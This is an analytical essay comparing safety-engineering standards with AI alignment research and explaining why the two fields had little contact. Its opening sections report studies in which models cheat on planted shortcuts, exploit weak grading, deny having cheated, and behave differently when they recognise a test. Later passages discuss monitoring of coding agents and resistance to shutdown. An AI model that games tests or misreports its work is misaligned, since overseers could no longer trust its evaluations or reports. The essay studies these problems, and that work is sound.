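The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, using long tasks in which the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas testers worry that models will do better in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest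 for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

A small experiment found that a newer model cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the change that testers fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a planted shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an extra line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and this one comes from a single task. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, and if that hint caused the drop, the result fits OpenAI's.

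The same post shows how such traps could lead a tester to overestimate how much better one model is than another. Across a set of them, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

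Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that the effect isn't confined to one task. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked those signs to a particular choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

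Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the signs of that awareness inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an April 2026 system card from Anthropic, reports that the model then cooperated more with human misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Other work suggests smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high score on *EvalDetectBench* therefore doesn't show that a model games its tests, though there is enough evidence that testers can no longer assume it doesn't.

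### Why more tests do not help

The test hours in ISO 21448 and the samples in EASA's generalisation objective both serve to estimate a failure rate and apply it to later use. That step requires, for each kind of situation,

*P*(failure | situation, test) = *P*(failure | situation, real use)

Test results for a frozen pedestrian detector carry over to the road if the test images are like those on the road, because the boxes it draws depend only on the image. If the detector does better in tests than on the road, the cause is a difference in the images, such as simulated streets that are too tidy. Engineers can look for that difference and replace the test images with recordings from real roads.

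A frontier model would also respond the same way in testing as in real use, apart from chance, if the input were exactly the same. But testers can seldom reproduce real inputs exactly. An invented company, a convenient temptation or a neatly worded task may be enough to show that the situation is a test, and these clues can affect the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

Suppose a model passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The usual calculation puts its failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But suppose the model recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. The results then no longer support that bound for real use.

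| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still carry information | Limit on the failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If testers knew the share, they could correct for it by running more tests, except in the last row. They don't know it, and it may rise with the next model. They also can't rely on a safety margin, because OpenAI's results show that the error can also go the other way. Testers need to know how the model behaves in deployment, and a bigger sample only makes their estimate of its behavior in tests more precise.

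*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, with alignment research, which must provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent, even under conditions that no evaluation contained. The paper borrows from safety-critical engineering the idea that a claim should survive severe attempts to refute it, and it treats the 0.1% of cases that a model fails as more informative than the 99.9% that it passes. This is good advice for testing a detector, but a model that recognises severe tests might fail only outside them.

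The car industry has had a version of this problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Frontier developers can similarly test models on real conversations. In one technique that Li and colleagues examined, testers remove the last response from a real conversation and have the new model write another. This should work well for everyday faults. It is less useful for rare ones, because a diesel car pollutes on every drive, whereas few real conversations give a model the chance to steal its own weights. Testers have to invent those situations, which are probably the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

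### Three shared problems

Much of the alignment agenda set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) would still look familiar to a car engineer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the agenda's five problems as negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Some of these have close counterparts in the standards.

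**An insufficient specification and a misspecified goal.** Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five frontier models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute gave them cybersecurity tasks. An engineer using ISO 21448 might call this a gap in the specification, if the task rewarded a solution without ruling out every illegitimate way to reach it. A detector whose training data included no wheelchairs has a similar gap. But the detector merely fails in cases the specification doesn't cover, while a capable model can search for the gap and exploit it. Most of the five models also would not admit to cheating when asked, so testers can't rely on a model's own account to find what they left out.

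The work clothes that the SMIRK braking system had not seen in training were probably both a triggering condition and a shift in the data. But a triggering condition need not involve a shift, since glare can blind a camera even if the training images contain plenty of it. Conversely, the shift that worries alignment researchers most may be the one from testing to real use. SMIRK's engineers could add work clothes to their training images, but no one can test how a model behaves when it isn't being tested.

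In both fields, when people don't fully trust a system, they arrange for a person or another system to stop it. A run-time monitor on a drone measures the drone's position independently of the network that flies it. Supervising a coding agent is harder, because people can't read everything it does. Developers typically have a second AI read the agent's actions and written reasoning, so the monitor depends on evidence that the agent produces. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Aviation doesn't rely on monitors alone, either. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review's conclusion that run-time monitoring, mathematical proof and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some of the objectives for certification.

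### Whether alignment is safety engineering

These overlaps support the view that alignment is a young branch of safety engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of research methods in the field, calls AI safety an "organic evolution" of traditional research on technological safety. It compares the study of a network's internals to the rigorous analysis that engineers have always done. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept much of this. They describe work on distributional shift as making components more reliable, and work on misspecified rewards as hazard identification and analysis.

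Harding and Kirk-Giannini still reject safety engineering as a definition of the field, because it would exclude research that uses other methods. Their examples include theoretical work on whether intelligent agents in general have reasons to seek power, philosophical work on which values a system should follow, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. Funders might neglect such work, and governments might not consult the people who do it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They object to limiting the field to catastrophes for the same reason.

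They also say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Security engineers routinely plan for intelligent opponents, so this claim is too strong if it means that no engineers have had to. In Khlaaf's distinction, safety engineers protect the surroundings from the system, while security engineers protect the system from attackers. A scheming model is new because the danger to the surroundings and the attack on the safeguards both come from the system itself, so neither profession's usual way of dividing the problem fits.

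Unlike both sides, Khlaaf denies that alignment is a kind of safety. In her view, making a system do what people intend is a matter of meeting requirements, while safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system does so. Her example is a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement and still cause a crash, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force a law-abiding road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. She thinks developers who equate safety with meeting the intent have excused themselves from the harder part of the work.

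Khlaaf also criticised borrowing failure modes and effects analysis, because the method suits random hardware failures and not design faults. Clymer and colleagues based their procedure on it a year later, but the criticism applies less to their work because they use the method mainly to organise an argument.

Her separation of intent from harm is right for the car and also applies to frontier models. A model that faithfully helps its user can still injure somebody else, so engineers also need a hazard analysis. But the separation assumes that engineers can add a safety requirement and then check that the system meets it. If a model may follow the rule about lane boundaries only when it recognises a test, passing the test does not establish that it will follow the rule on the road. Engineers would then need to answer the alignment question before they could rely on any safety requirement.

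## Why the two bodies of work had little contact

Until about 2024, few engineers seem to have read alignment research, and few alignment researchers seem to have read the standards. This is surprising if engineers need an answer to the alignment question before they can rely on a safety requirement. The evidence that they read so little of each other's work is thin, though, and the two groups met more often than their reference lists suggest.

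### One alignment paper in 69 references

Of the 69 references in the AMLAS guidance (Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), one is about alignment, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). None of the 34 entries in the reference list of EASA's 2024 guidance is about alignment, though the footnotes cite further sources. The free preview of ISO/PAS 8800 stops before the bibliography, but the introduction explains how the document relates to five other publications on AI safety, all from ISO or its partner organisation IEC.

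Low counts of alignment citations don't prove much by themselves, because alignment was a small field. About 50 of the AMLAS references concern machine learning or its uses. If 2% of all machine learning papers had been about alignment (an invented share), 50 papers picked at random would have included one on average, the same number as AMLAS cites. EASA lists only about six academic works on machine learning, so the most likely number there would have been zero. But references aren't picked at random, and research on AI safety is more relevant to a guide to safe machine learning than to most other work in the field, so one alignment paper among AMLAS's 69 references still looks low.

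The lists also show only what the engineers cited. AI safety researchers at least knew that safety engineering existed. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, count a 2013 paper called "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" among the field's general surveys. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that parts of software safety engineering apply to AI but warns against relying on those methods alone. Neither work shows that alignment researchers had studied DO-178C or ISO 21448. By 2026 at least one had, since *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites both DO-178C and the FAA's limits on failure rates.

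### Citation studies of safety and ethics

Two large studies measure how far apart AI researchers are, but both compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as biased decisions.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It finds that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The conferences cover machine learning, language processing, ethics and security. They don't include SAFECOMP, the safety engineering conference where Gauerhof and colleagues presented their requirements for pedestrian detection, so the study would not count a paper that an alignment researcher and a car engineer wrote together for that conference.

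*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to judge how 3,555 papers on AI safety or AI ethics treat the other field. The model classed 95.4% of them as "disengagement". The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. A paper on a better way to train a network on noisy data may have no reason to discuss ethics. A study of engineers and alignment researchers would have the same problem, because a paper on lidar may have no reason to discuss scheming.

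The 2026 study also probably leaves out much of the work on cars and aircraft. It builds on data from *AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier review by the same two researchers, and uses the same selection rules. One rule excludes papers whose results apply only to a very particular use, so a paper about one braking system would probably be left out. The earlier review also excluded posts on forums such as LessWrong, which it calls central platforms for some AI safety communities.

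So neither study can settle whether engineers and alignment researchers ignored each other, but both make it more plausible. If people who attend the same conferences rarely write together, people who attend different ones probably do so even less. A direct test would count the citations between engineering conferences, standards and alignment papers for each year since 2016 and compare them with the number expected from the size of each field.

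### Where the two groups met

Car researchers took up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* quickly. The paper, published in June 2016, was about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. Fifteen months later, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* applied two problems from the earlier paper to self-driving cars. A car that learns from rewards might break traffic laws to arrive sooner, which is a negative side effect. If it loses reward for driving too close to other vehicles, it might exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance, which is reward hacking.

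The researchers, from the University of Waterloo, concluded that such hazards may be unique to machine learning but still fit ISO 26262, because engineers can trace them to faults in the reward. This may be one reason the exchange didn't go further, since an engineer who can treat a bad reward as another fault has little need to follow the alignment literature.

Regular meetings began in 2019 with two workshop series, SafeAI and AISafety, held alongside large AI conferences. In October 2018, Gleirscher forwarded SafeAI's first call for papers from the University of York to a system safety mailing list (*CfP*, 2018). The call, reproduced in EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, listed reward hacking, scalable oversight and artificial general intelligence alongside standards, certification and experience with cars. One of the organisers came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER),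 which studies threats to human survival. CSER wrote in *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".

| Workshop | From safety engineering and industry | From alignment and long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAI, Honolulu, January 2019 | An organiser from Lockheed Martin | An organiser from CSER and an invited talk on value alignment |
| AISafety, Macao, August 2019 | An invited talk by McDermid, Jia and Habli of York | Organisers from Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute |
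| SafeAI, online, February 2021 | McDermid as an organiser, with Philip Koopman and Rick Salay among the reviewers | Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna among the reviewers |

(The organisers of the first workshop appear in CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), and the invited talks in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* and dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*.)

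In the 2021 programme, the two groups had papers in the same session. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports 44 submissions and 13 full papers. Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks, who both reviewed the draft of AMLAS, had a paper in that session on whether coverage measures are useful for neural networks. Another was co-written by Joar Skalse, whose later definition of reward hacking is the one AMLAS-RL uses. Three other contributions dealt with negative side effects. The papers on automated driving were spread over several sessions, and nothing in their titles suggests that they used alignment research.

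Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a venue but talk past each other. The term seems to fit these workshops fairly well, although each session also had a debate and a critical review of its papers. The organisers knew how varied their audience was. At the 2022 workshop, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned that it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today" and asked for constructive discussion (*The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2022).

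The two groups shared more in their technical work on robustness and verification. AMLAS cites Reluplex, the program that proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also cites it, as an example of the severe testing that alignment needs. Reluplex's lead author, Guy Katz, reviewed papers for SafeAI in 2021.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, a wider survey by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, sorts 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and unusual inputs, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which includes whether an AI system would accept correction. A car engineer would recognise most of these subjects. The overlap with car engineering was largest on problems that could be studied without a theory of what the system was trying to achieve.

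### Different problems and different customers

The simplest explanation is that the two groups work on different problems. Someone testing a frozen pedestrian detector has no use for research on scheming. Conversely, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that alignment can't adopt aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Alignment researchers have no long record of failures to estimate a rate from, their types of failure are not well defined, and the systems keep changing. These differences explain much of the lack of contact, but not why so few people followed up the problems the groups shared. Side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift were on the alignment agenda from 2016, and engineers could see at once what the first two would mean for a car.

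Money and law may explain more. Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval, so their engineers produce the evidence that the regulator asks for. EASA's guidance didn't cover learning from rewards until 2026, so before then a study of reward hacking would not have helped an applicant get approval. Companies are also unlikely to publish speculation about failures that no regulator has mentioned if they are as wary of liability as SMIRK's industrial partners.

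AI laboratories, by contrast, could release a model without anyone's approval, so their researchers had no need to learn what an independent assessor would accept. In a small pilot study that fits this account, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even at that rate, independent checks would not have been routine, whereas AMLAS requires a separate verification team and UL 4600 requires an independent assessor.

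The two fields also had different funders. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which helped pay for AMLAS, has its roots in ship inspection. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes AI safety as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and gives high priority to preventing human extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that different funding sources may limit cooperation between safety and ethics, but they leave it to researchers who do fieldwork to study the effect of institutions and incentives.

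EASA's own guidance may contain the best evidence for the institutional explanation. AI ethics was as foreign to aircraft certification as alignment was, yet it takes up the last 27 pages of the 2024 document. There, EASA adapted a questionnaire on trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group to aviation, question by question. It did so because European AI policy had made these questions hard for a European agency to ignore, while no comparable policy supported work on alignment.

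One of the adapted questions is very close to an alignment problem. The Commission's experts asked whether developers had provided a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely. EASA replaced "abort" with "override", since a stop button may not suit every system, such as an aircraft in flight. It then addressed the question through safety analysis, security, explanations for the user and written requirements. Alignment researchers had studied for years whether a system that pursues a goal might resist being switched off. EASA reached the same subject through European policy, and it had no reason to consult those researchers about the systems it was approving.

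The workshops are evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Lockheed Martin and two organisations concerned with human extinction each let an employee help run them. Employers and funders evidently allowed contact, but they offered few rewards for turning it into joint work.

### Sold standards and free preprints

Access was another obstacle. An ISO committee of vehicle electronics experts wrote ISO/PAS 8800, and readers have to buy it to see more than the preview. Alignment researchers are used to free papers and may never see the text of a standard, let alone the committee's arguments about it.

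Engineers had a different difficulty with alignment research, since a standards committee can hardly base a requirement on blog comments and can't use unpublished results. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting AI safety work never reached peer-reviewed journals or conferences. Some of it appeared as preprints, and some only in blogs and the comments below them. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, had even decided to keep most of its work unpublished for security reasons.

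But much of the engineering work was free. Anyone could download AMLAS or EASA's guidance, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* was a preprint. The price of standards can explain why alignment researchers didn't cite ISO 21448, but not why they paid so little attention to AMLAS. The York engineers were also willing to cite preprints. AMLAS cites six, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### Who does the work

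The two kinds of research also came from different workplaces. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Hawkins and colleagues thank 12 people for reviewing the draft of AMLAS, including staff of the British defence laboratory DSTL, Bosch, the self-driving company Argo AI and the health service. None of the 12 came from a laboratory that builds frontier models. One reviewer, Simon Burton, later led the work on ISO/PAS 8800, so some of the same experts influenced several of the engineering documents.

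Researchers disagree about the history of AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* says the field began with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and ethics partly to safety engineering, including a well-known 1984 book on industrial accidents. A student who learns only the first account is less likely to look for answers in Leveson's work or in DO-178C.

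Some researchers had contact with both fields, and John McDermid of York is the clearest example. He gave the invited talk in Macao in 2019 with Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, and he helped to organise SafeAI from 2020 to 2022. McDermid, Jia and Habli also wrote the comparison of "upstream" and "downstream" safety in 2025. By then they had been in contact with alignment researchers for about six years, so a lack of introductions can't be the whole explanation. The small number of people like them probably matters more. If the links between safety and ethics are any guide, most contact between two fields depends on a few researchers, and it can fall sharply when they move on to other work.

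### Doubts about each other's premises

An engineer who heeds the FAA's warning against personifying AI may find alignment research hard to accept, because it often describes models as deceiving their testers or pursuing their own aims. EASA's proposed guidance also excludes artificial general intelligence, the subject of much early alignment research.

Alignment researchers had their own doubts about the engineers' approach, which begins with a list of requirements. Many of them think no such list can be complete. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) repeats a standard example, a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. A real home contains so many kinds of things the robot could damage that designers are unlikely to write a penalty for each one. If that is right, tracing every behaviour to a requirement won't make the robot safe.

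Both sides recognised that a specification can be incomplete, though they may not have realised how close they were on this point. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* reported in 2017 that recognising a pedestrian might be "inherently unspecifiable". Engineers responded by writing down what they could, limiting where the car may drive and adding independent checks. Some alignment researchers tried to make the system itself allow for what the specification left out, an approach that a robot could use alongside the engineers' measures. One such method, inverse reward design, treats the reward that designers wrote as incomplete, which helps a robot avoid some side effects they forgot to mention.

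The FAA's warning is mainly about who bears responsibility, so it isn't a real obstacle either. A researcher can measure whether a model behaves differently in tests, and still hold its developer responsible, without treating the model as a person. A more serious dispute is over where safety comes from. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the usual technical view of AI safety from the standpoint of system safety, and relies mostly on Leveson. It responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of AI risks, and welcomes the fact that the report recommends system safety approaches at all. The earlier problem was mostly that the two sides didn't read each other's work, which they now do.

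### What the dates suggest

Both efforts took shape in 2016, when work on ISO 21448 began and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Over the next seven years, workshops and occasional citations connected the two, but neither side built much on this contact. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later the British government held the first international summit on AI safety.

After that the exchange grew quickly. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind took inspiration from system safety in proposing a way to assess generative AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recount. The first papers on safety cases for frontier models followed in 2024. That December, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which has short sections on value alignment, and the York engineers published their responses in 2025 and 2026.

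| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems | Contact grows when both sides work on similar systems | It grew after general-purpose models spread, but the shared problems of 2016 had attracted little joint work |
| Regulators, employers and funders | Contact grows when somebody with authority asks for evidence of safety | Frontier researchers adopted the safety case within about a year of the first summit |
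| Access to documents | Contact grows when documents become free | AMLAS was free from February 2021, three years before the main borrowing began |
| Different people | Contact grows slowly, as people meet | A few people met regularly from 2019, but the growth came suddenly |
| Doubts about premises | Contact grows after one side changes its mind | The FAA issued its warning in 2024, just as contact was growing |

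The dates make access and doubts about premises the least likely main causes. They don't fully distinguish the effect of general-purpose models spreading from the effect of government demands, because the two came only a year apart. Frontier researchers first borrowed the safety case, a document meant to persuade someone else to approve a system, rather than AMLAS's requirements for data or the search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448. This may point to government demands, since researchers who mainly wanted help with a technical problem would probably have started with something else. However, the safety case is also the most general of these methods, so it would have been the easiest to borrow whatever the reason.

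EASA's next guidance may provide a better test, because it extends to reinforcement learning and therefore to badly specified rewards. The problem has changed, but the agency's duties, staff and governing law are much the same. If EASA uses alignment research on rewards in the final text, that would favour the view that people read each other's work once they share a problem. If it develops its own answer without that research, incentives and professional habits would look more important.
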